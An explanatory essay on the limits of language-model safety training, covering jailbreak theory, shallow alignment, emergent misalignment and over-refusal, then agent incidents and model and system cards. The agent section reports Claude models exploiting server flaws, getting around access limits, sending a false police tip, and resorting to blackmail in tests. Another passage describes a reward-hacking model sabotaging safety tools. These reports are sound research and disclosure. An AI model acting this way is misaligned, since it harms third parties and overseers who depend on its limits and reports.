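Suppose that before safety training, a model helps with a harmful request 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. Helping has a reward of −2, refusing has a reward of +2, and $\lambda$ is 1. Multiplying 0.6 by $e^{-2}$ and 0.4 by $e^{2}$ gives about 0.08 and 2.96. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a 2.7% chance of helping and a 97.3% chance of refusing. Halving $\lambda$ reduces the chance of helping to 0.05%, but no finite reward brings it to zero.

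Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows what kind of change to expect. Training reweights the answers the model could already give. No step finds and deletes what the model has learned about poisons, which is why other people can undo the training of an open-weight model.

### Flawed feedback and narrow coverage

Early criticism focused on the human feedback used in training. In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues surveyed the problems of training on human preferences. Judges make mistakes, disagree with one another and struggle to assess answers on subjects they don't know well. A reward model trained on their choices can pick up their errors and add its own. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* calculates the best result any method could reach from a given starting model and reward, but it assumes an ideal reward model, which no developer has.

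A faulty reward can cause problems beyond the task it was meant to teach. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment, published in November 2025, on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The experiment used real coding environments that the company had used in developing Claude. The experimental model went on to sabotage safety tools and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do either.

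Models sometimes fail on requests that almost any judge would agree they should refuse, such as how to burgle a house, so bad feedback doesn't explain every failure. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in 2023 that training to be helpful can conflict with training to refuse, and that refusal training covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do. Karne's experiment supports the point about coverage, because Gemma answered far more of the harmful requests when they were worded indirectly than when the same requests were worded bluntly. A competent judge would presumably have rejected both kinds of answer, so poor generalisation from one wording to another is a more likely cause than bad feedback.

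Developers can add refusal examples for missing situations once they know about them. But a general-purpose model can handle more languages, formats and subjects than anyone can list, and each new ability adds situations that the examples may not cover.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Even much better training may not close the gaps. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any probability of behaving badly, however small, some prompt will bring that behaviour out.

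They describe the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed a prompt. Every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for the behaviour in question, such as politeness. The first assumption is that $P_-$ exists with some weight above zero, and that its average score stays at or below a negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt.

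A prompt changes the weights, because a language model continues a text in keeping with what came before. The second assumption is that the two sources differ enough for each sentence to be informative about which of them is at work. The number $\beta$ is the least information that a sentence written by $P_-$ gives on average. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

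sentences that pulls the average score of the whole model below $\gamma + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes.

The logarithm makes this result uncomfortable. From experiments with the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives these prompt lengths:

| Initial weight of the bad source | Sentences needed if β = 5 | Sentences needed if β = 20 |
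|---|---|---|
| about 1 in 66 million | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| about 1 in 11 trillion | 6.7 | 1.7 |

Making the behaviour about 160,000 times rarer lengthens the required prompt by fewer than three sentences. Developer instructions placed before the user's text increase the required length in proportion to their own length. Refusals earlier in the conversation also increase it, because they become part of the text that the model continues. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best one adds only $\ln n$ inside the brackets.

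How much of this applies to real models depends on whether they fit the assumptions, and nobody knows how to separate a real model into $P_-$ and $P_+$. For their experiments, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for $P_-$. The safety-trained version of the same model then changed its behaviour after about three sentences, as their estimates implied. That is encouraging for the theory, but the tests concerned agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which show in almost any sentence on the subject. A correct recipe for a nerve agent requires a willing tone but also knowledge and accuracy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

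The theorem also applies only to a fixed model on its own, not to a system in which a filter screens the exchange or the provider can ban the account. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could serve as a guardrail, but if the estimates in the table are roughly right, prompts would have to be limited to a few sentences, which few customers would accept.

They also conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. In their experiments, the estimate of $\beta$ was five times higher for the safety-trained model than for the base model. This evidence is thin because it covers only two behaviours and relies on the same stand-ins.

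### Safety in the first few words

A more concrete explanation concerns where in an answer the training takes effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested small Llama and Gemma models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

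The researchers then made the base models, which had received no safety training, begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary writing that an apology and a refusal are rarely followed by instructions. A model can therefore score very well on a safety test even if its safety training taught it little more than an opening phrase.

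Current methods seem to take this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models' probabilities at each position in a set of harmful answers. These probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

If safety training only makes the first token of a harmful answer less likely, an ordinary test would not reveal the gap. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the answer has a probability of 0.8 once the token is in place. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.4. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the whole answer's probability falls to 0.0008. The model looks safe, but if an answer ever starts with that token, the rest is as likely as before.

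Both stages of training give the model little practice at stopping a harmful answer once it has begun. The example answers that people write never start to help with a crime and then stop mid-sentence. In the reward stage, the model learns from answers it has written itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so it is rarely rewarded for stopping partway through one.

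Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by adding the missing examples. They trained Llama further on 256 artificial answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. When given the start of a harmful answer, the original model continued it harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on how much of the answer was in place. The retrained model did so in 3% to 5%. Two other kinds of attack succeeded 37% to 84% of the time against the original model and 1% to 19% of the time against the retrained one. On a general test of usefulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

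The evidence for shallow training as a cause is stronger than the evidence for the other explanations, because the researchers changed the training and the failures became much rarer. Some attacks still worked nearly a fifth of the time, which suggests that shallow training is only part of the problem.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard direct preference optimisation on three models. The staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 with the standard method to 9.0 with the staged one, on the study's scale. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones increasingly clearly as the answer goes on, when read at the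 special markers that normally open the model's turn. A model may therefore carry a usable signal that its answer is harmful while still writing it.

Further training can also easily undo shallow safety training. Many companies adapt a safety-trained model to their own work by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Samsum, a harmless collection of chat summaries, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Gemma's rate hardly changed. A modified procedure that keeps the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values held Llama's rate to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. A provider that offers fine-tuning on its own computers could require such a procedure.

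### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also cause harmful behaviour unrelated to a failure to refuse. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. When people then asked it about other subjects, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it in many models with incorrect advice, reward hacking and even data that looks harmless.

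The effect is often large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models, each narrowly fine-tuned on one subject: medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject, with eight answers per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

Measured misalignment rates depend heavily on how researchers score answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers several times, using different AI judges and slightly different rules for scores exactly on a threshold. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Many studies also use only about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.

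Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% were judged misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour and similar topics. They suggest that some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may be the general disturbance that any unusual training causes. A rate of 5% on such a test is therefore weak evidence of anything sinister. Rates of 27% to 35% are harder to explain this way, though the studies used different questions and judges.

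To address these objections, Domingues and colleagues designed a larger test with 3,202 items on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the content of the answers matters, and fine-tuning on the subject alone does little. This is compatible with Gupta's result, because the controls learned from ordinary good answers, while Gupta's model learned from strange ones.

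Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in different ways. In earlier work that Domingues and colleagues cite, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. A single score would hide this difference from a developer deciding what to fix. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the variation between individual models may be due to chance.

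Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread to other behaviour. One explanation is that the base model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, and that training on bad examples strengthens the villain character as a whole. Another emphasises the intent implied by the examples, and a third emphasises the training process itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning partly brings out existing differences, which is consistent with the first explanation but does not establish it.

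In safety training, developers show a model a limited number of refusals and hope that the good behavior will spread to other situations. Emergent misalignment is evidence that training can have such broad effects, and that later training can accidentally reverse them. Domingues and colleagues report that known countermeasures reduce emergent misalignment but don't eliminate it. Some only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts.

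### Over-refusal

Over-refusal can arise when training penalizes helping with a harmful request more than refusing a harmless one. Suppose the reward system deducts 10 points for the first mistake and 1 point for the second. Refusing then scores better on average whenever the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 1 in 11. A model may refuse to explain how to kill a stubborn computer process simply because it has learned too little about computing to put the chance of harm below that threshold.

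Developers can correct over-refusal by rewarding helpfulness on harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores for such requests, one from a reward model that favours useful answers and one from an AI judge that looks for refusals. Unlike a simple count of refusals, the paper's five-point scale distinguishes degrees of refusal, from a direct answer to a reply that rejects even safe related requests or scolds the user.

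For text, the correction seems to have largely worked, at least on familiar tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tests six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, 5,914 of them harmless. The classic over-refusal tests leave little room for improvement. Developers have had these test sets for years, so a good score may partly reflect training aimed at them.

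Models that process speech and other sounds are far behind. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests them on requests that seem harmful but aren't. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of these and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The study found that the models made too little use of the background in a recording, which often shows that a request is innocent. Adding a written description of the background reduced over-refusal on average in every model. The models could evidently use the information in text but neglected it in audio, so this looks like the coverage problem again, this time leading models to refuse harmless requests.

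### When the model acts

Refusal training mostly concerns how a model responds to a request. An agent also chooses actions on a website or a server, and it may do harm while carrying out a request that nobody would want it to refuse.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several such cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude models had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal.

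Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which asked for tips about the murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police in October.

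Anthropic believes the model was only producing sample content, not trying to mislead anyone. The company attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Persistence also accounts for much of an agent's usefulness. A developer that rewards finished tasks has to teach the model to distinguish bugs from deliberate access restrictions, and the two can look the same to the model during a task.

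Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents use such workarounds. A rate is available for another test, in which the UK's AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access and without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. Ordinary use would almost certainly give a much lower rate, because this task called for hacking and the model's training had little support from filters.

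Serious incidents seem to be rare in Anthropic's own records. After four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). However, only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, so most of the runs may have offered no opportunity for such an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

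Training has improved agents' behaviour where developers had a clear failure to work on. In earlier experiments, Claude and other leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. The Jerusalem Post reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in tests, and that all of them scored perfectly on Anthropic's evaluations of this kind of misconduct. Anthropic has since looked for related failures in other settings, and its case studies include agents that altered records or hid a change to a program.

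Claude Haiku 4.5, the first model with the perfect score, also sent the false tip to the police. Its training had dealt with dramatic conflicts between an AI system and its employer, but it sent the tip during a dull task with an incomplete list of prohibitions. A Korean summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports Anthropic's view that clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of the cases. But users give agents vague tasks every day, and Anthropic accepts that, at least for now, training alone will not make up for what the instructions leave out. It therefore combines training with classifiers and other defences, and has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such actions.

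## What can documentation do that filters and safety training cannot?

Filters and safety training act on the exchange between a user and a model. Some harms cannot be detected from that exchange, so even perfect filters and safety training would not prevent them.

### Harms outside a single exchange

An accountant and a fraudster could ask a model, in the same words, for a polite email telling an employee to pay the attached invoice, and both would get the same text. The fraud lies in the fake invoice and the false sender's name, and the model receives neither. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building "a computer that can't be used for bad things". They think the AI community has wrongly assumed that safety is a property of the model. They trace several practices to this assumption, including companies'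 heavy spending on attacking their own models before release and policymakers' search for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts a number of their points but rejects the blanket claim that safety is not a model property. Some safety measures make sense in the model, and others in the surrounding system or where the model is used. Anthropic's weapons filters support the reply, because hardly anyone has an innocent need for detailed instructions for a nerve agent. Whether the invoice email is harmful, however, depends on its purpose. The company that carries the email has a better chance of stopping the fraud, since it can notice that a new account has sent the same invoice to 4,000 strangers. Documentation can't reveal a user's purpose either, but the company can learn from it what a model is able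 to produce and which checks the developer has left to others.

A filter that examines outputs one at a time can miss bias that is detectable across the whole set. If a model draws men in 970 of 1,000 pictures of chief executives, something is wrong with the set, but the filter would pass every picture because each is unobjectionable on its own. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI*, use chief executives as an example of an imbalance that a model can pick up from the world and reproduce.

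Refusals can be biased too. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, cite evidence that safeguards make language models refuse requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality, religion or sexual orientation mentioned. Each refusal may look like reasonable caution on its own, and auditors often overlook the pattern because they discard refusals as missing data.

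OpenAI's notes for developers describe how the company tried to correct a bias connected with demographic words in its own moderation filter. It filled in sentence templates such as "X is selfish" with either a demographic group, which made a hateful sentence, or an object such as a black blanket, which made a harmless one. Adding 69,000 of these examples to an earlier version raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI says this reduced the bias only "to some degree".

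Other wrongs happen before the model produces anything. An artist whose paintings a developer used without permission has the same complaint even if the model's outputs are harmless or it never produces any. Labelling the data can also harm people. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff et al., 2026) cites well-documented psychological harm among people who have to view child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for content moderation, police work or data labelling. It also notes that investigators have found CSAM in datasets used to train popular models. Including those images in a dataset wrongs the children in them, even if no output resembles the images.

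### Datasheets

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a document for recording where data comes from. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet listing its characteristics and recommended uses. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The questions also cover whether the people in the data consented and how much the workers who gathered it earned.

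A team that works through these questions before collecting data can still ask for consent or drop a source, but afterwards the datasheet can only disclose what the team did. That disclosure may still help the people affected. Chen and colleagues mention Have I Been Trained, a tool that lets artists search for their work in public datasets such as LAION-5B, but no such tool can search a dataset that its owner keeps secret. They also cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models for their tasks. A buyer who pays for human judgements may therefore receive some generated by AI, and would have to ask how the seller checked for this.

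The contents of a dataset can also indicate risks that it is illegal to test for. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blonde people without glasses and people with other hair colours wearing glasses. The models could then generate blonde people with glasses, though the training data contained none. In a variant with black hair, a model trained with 250 pictures of glasses, about 6% of the training data, produced the missing combination more than a quarter of the time under the most effective sampling method. With 64 pictures, the rate was about 9%.

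The researchers chose hair and glasses as harmless stand-ins. They worry that a generator trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography could combine the two in the same way. US law prohibits developers and researchers from checking this by prompting a model for CSAM, so a record of what the training data contained may be the best evidence they have. Kale and colleagues want governments to require developers to disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM. The experiments used small models and simple attributes, so they don't establish how thorough the filtering would have to be for a commercial generator.

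### Model cards and system cards

A datasheet describes a dataset but not the models trained on it. To document those models, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, each with nine sections.

| Section of a model card | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact address |
| Intended use | Purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses it advises against |
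| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, thresholds, and how the developer estimated uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Test sets, the reasons for choosing them, and how the developer prepared them |
| Training data | The same for the training data, as far as the developer can disclose it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors |
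| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable harms and steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps, and further tests that users should run |

The factors and the quantitative analyses contribute most to exposing bias. Suppose a face detector finds 90% of lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men, but only 70% of darker-skinned women. If the groups are equal in size, the rate is 80% both for women and for darker-skinned people. Only results broken down by both gender and skin tone show that the detector performs worst on darker-skinned women.

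The intended-use section of a model's documentation can help address misuse that depends on the user's purpose. For example, a developer can state that it tested a model for drafting letters but never for screening job applicants. This won't stop anyone from using the model to screen applicants, but it makes it harder for an employer to claim later that they had no reason for caution.

Users of a product rarely deal with the model alone, and Vladimirova and colleagues argue that fairness depends partly on the product and its safeguards. If a filter refuses some groups more often than others, a card for the underlying model won't show it. A system card covers the whole product, including its safeguards, and can also alert outsiders to new risks. In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI warns that the new version's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes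 than version 2.0 did. A newsroom that verifies photographs could use that warning even if it never uses the product.

### How a document can lead to less harm

Unlike a filter, which blocks images automatically, a document reduces harm only if somebody reads it, or learns something by writing it, and then acts differently.

That person may be a buyer choosing between tools. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, describe two ways of detecting new abuse images. Some vendors train a classifier on confirmed CSAM. Others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age, which avoids training on illegal material but can miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A platform needs to know which method it is buying, but vendors typically don't disclose this. In the experience of François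 and colleagues, organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them. If so, the lack of documentation leaves some platforms without a child-safety tool.

A company that already uses a tool can add whatever check the tool lacks, but only if it knows what is missing. For example, if it knows that its classifier does badly on a certain kind of image, it can send more of those images to human reviewers or change the platform so that it relies less on the classifier. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* names tools that developers can combine for this purpose, including lists of known abuse images and classifiers from Google and the child-safety organisation Thorn.

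Outsiders can use documentation to test a developer's claims. Rando and colleagues had to reconstruct the forbidden concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter before they could examine what it missed, and a published list would have spared them that step. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) cites research on image recognition as evidence that greater transparency reduces racial bias. That research followed up on audits in which outsiders publicly named the companies with biased products. Such public criticism probably puts more pressure on a company than a card it writes about itself, so the evidence supports outside testing more than it supports model cards.

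Writing documentation may also lead a developer to notice a fault. Kale and colleagues describe it as a natural pause for assessing safeguards, and they cite a study in which filling in model cards prompted developers to think more about ethical questions. This benefit has the least support, because a developer can think about a question and still release the model unchanged.

### OpenAI's card for its child-safety classifier

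Child safety shows unusually clearly what a card adds, because the field had none until November 2026. Platforms recognise known abuse images by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that specialists have already verified. A new image has no stored fingerprint, so platforms need a classifier to estimate whether it shows abuse. According to François and colleagues, fewer than five commercial classifiers do this.

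OpenAI released another CSAM classifier on 16 November 2026, as it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and published a model card with it. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free software for safety teams, was OpenAI's launch partner. ROOST's president, Camille François, and Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards, both co-wrote the call for such cards and the article by Rodriguez and colleagues. Their praise for the card therefore carries somewhat less weight, but the figures they cite are OpenAI's own and are mostly unflattering to the company.

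Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse, which saves reviewers time and spares them distress. The estimate doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools miss.

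Early users of the classifier reported results that are hard to compare. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. Only SafetyKit's figure measures recall, the share of actual cases detected, and it excludes photographs.

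OpenAI's model card (2026) goes well beyond these headlines, with sections on the composition of the data, the removal of duplicate images, training, tests on stored and live images, intended uses, known limitations, and building the classifier into a larger child-safety system. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse material in the United States, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases.

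The most important result is the breakdown by race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. An overall figure would have hidden this gap. If images tagged as Black made up a tenth of the test set and the signal caught 87% of the rest, its overall recall would still be about 84%.

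A platform that reads the breakdown can lower the classifier's threshold, which should catch more abuse in every group but will also give reviewers more harmless images to check. Lowering the threshold only for images of Black children would require another program to predict each child's race, and that program would make errors too. The platform can also rely more on signals that don't depend on the picture, such as user reports and account history. It should keep hash matching, which works equally well on any known image.

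The benefit of adding a second classifier is hard to predict. Suppose the second one also missed 38.7% of abusive images tagged as Black. If the two classifiers' misses were independent, about 15% of these images would get past both. If the misses had a correlation of 0.5, about 27% would. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that no other developer publishes such figures, so a platform can't tell whether a rival classifier would catch the images the first one misses. They expect similar biases elsewhere, because researchers have found demographic disparities in both text moderation and image filtering for years. One good card is therefore much less useful than several would be.

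According to ROOST, OpenAI also discloses that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that the company has not tested it on video. Without that disclosure, a video service could have assumed that the classifier would work on individual frames. The card also explains why precision, the share of flagged images that are truly abusive, can be much lower on real traffic than in a test. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 99.9% of its flags are right. On a platform where only 100 of 1,000,000 uploads are abusive, about 8% of its flags are right, so a platform that hired reviewers based on the test would hire far too few.

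The racial gap is hard to interpret, partly because its reliability depends on the number of images tested. If a test set contained 31 abusive images tagged as Black and a classifier caught 19 of them, its true recall for such images could easily be between 45% and 75%. With 1,000 images and the same share caught, the range would be about 58% to 64%. The tags are also imprecise because, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. A group may include children with very different skin tones, and the classifier might do badly on only some of them.

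The detection rates also don't show why the gap exists. The training data may have included too few images of Black children, or the images may have differed in lighting, quality or the kind of abuse shown. More training images would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second. Recall also doesn't measure how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless family photographs of each group, which matters to parents who might face an investigation. Rodriguez and colleagues say that OpenAI should investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. Because the 61.3% figure is published, outsiders can at least check whether a later version does better, if OpenAI uses a comparable test.

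### Documenting the evaluation

Bias is harder to measure in a generative model than in a classifier because the result depends on what the tester asks the model to write or draw. Vladimirova and colleagues demonstrate this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. They had it write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, varying the task, wording and random settings for a total of 3,200 combinations. Averaged over all tasks, the largest gap between groups on any measure was six percentage points.

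The results looked different when separated by task. When the model continued a story, more than 5% of its texts contained stereotyped keywords for each of the four groups. When it wrote a personnel memo, the rate didn't exceed 5% for any group. An auditor who fails models above 5% would have failed this one on stories and passed it on memos, with no mistake in either audit. Counting keywords is a crude way to detect stereotypes, and with another threshold the two verdicts might have agreed. But a developer who can choose the task can pick one on which its model scores well.

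Image generators are sensitive to even smaller changes. Vladimirova and colleagues cite work in which replacing "a person" with "one person" in a prompt changed the demographics of the people SDXL and DALL·E 3 generated. They argue that existing model cards say too little about such choices for readers to compare results across models, and propose a supplement called a Fairness Card.

| What can change the result | What a developer would disclose on a Fairness Card |
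|---|---|
| Prompts | Types of task, templates, paraphrases, and how testers sampled them |
| Chance | Random settings, number of outputs per prompt, and margins of uncertainty |
| Refusals | Definition of a refusal, whether testers counted refusals, and rates for each group |
| Indirect cues | How testers changed a person's identity while controlling for cues such as names |
| Small groups | Which combinations of traits testers covered, with a minimum number of cases for each |
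| Scoring | AI graders or human raters, their instructions, and thresholds |
| Product settings | Filters and default instructions in use during the test |

Similar disclosures would help in research on emergent misalignment, where the choice of judge and scoring rules also changes the measured rate. Vladimirova and colleagues say the new card would be less urgent if large studies found that fairness verdicts stay the same across reasonable prompts and scoring methods, and that refusals don't disadvantage particular groups.

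A Fairness Card would let readers see that a developer had chosen flattering prompts, if they noticed, but it would not prevent that choice. Taking the choice away from developers would be more effective. For child safety, François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure set of verified images and run developers' classifiers on it. Developers would never handle the images, but would receive results for each type of content and demographic group in a standard form they could copy into a card. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent tests. ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools under Rebecca Portnoff, a lead author on the paper by Kale and colleagues.

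### Objections to relying on documents

Kale and colleagues point out that a card that helps a careful buyer find a well-protected model can also help an offender find a weak one. François and colleagues reply that secrecy is a poor defence and recommend several layers of defence instead. Rando and colleagues cited the same computer-security principle against secrecy when they discussed Stable Diffusion's filter. The comparison with computer security has limits, though. A software company can often publish a fix with the flaw, but OpenAI can't close a gap of more than 20 percentage points overnight, and the developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

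The danger depends largely on how much detail a developer publishes. A list of phrases that get past a filter amounts to instructions for evading it. A detection rate for a demographic group is far less useful to an offender, who can't tell from it whether a particular image will pass or how the platform's other checks will respond. It does show which children have less protection, which makes it uncomfortable to publish. Developers could reasonably share more detailed results only with vetted organisations, as OpenAI does with the classifier itself.

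Offenders also seem to need little help finding models with weak safeguards. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models adapted to produce it, already derive from open-source models, and that offenders work together to get around safeguards. The researchers looked for public cards for 14 widely used image and video generators and found none for five. The lack of public cards mainly disadvantages buyers, because an offender can experiment with a generator in ways that a law-abiding company cannot.

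Disclosure can put an honest developer at a disadvantage. Rodriguez and colleagues identify fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle, and François and colleagues describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to publish imperfect results while its competitors publish nothing. OpenAI is now associated with a figure of 61.3%, while rivals that may do worse have no figure. If buyers respond by choosing a rival that discloses nothing, other companies will conclude that disclosure loses customers.

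A card also doesn't bind anyone. Kale and colleagues argue that disclosing safeguards works only if release depends on having them, and at present a developer can truthfully state that its model has no protection against producing CSAM and release it anyway. The obligation has to come from outside the card, through law or conditions set by suppliers. François and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act is turning similar transparency requirements into law, but Kale and colleagues warn that mandatory disclosures may be too vague to be useful without clear standards for checking compliance. Among suppliers, OpenAI approves an organisation for its classifier only if the organisation has a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, so a platform can't read about the false alarms and still ban people automatically with no means of review.

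The weakest point in the case for documentation is the assumption that people use it. François and colleagues note that the Hugging Face platform hosts more than two million models, most with some form of documentation, and few people can have read more than a handful. They also describe organisations abandoning undocumented tools, but they draw on field experience and have no comparison to show that those organisations would have kept the tools if they had come with cards. Kale and colleagues cite research in which a card's format affected how well non-specialists could interpret it.

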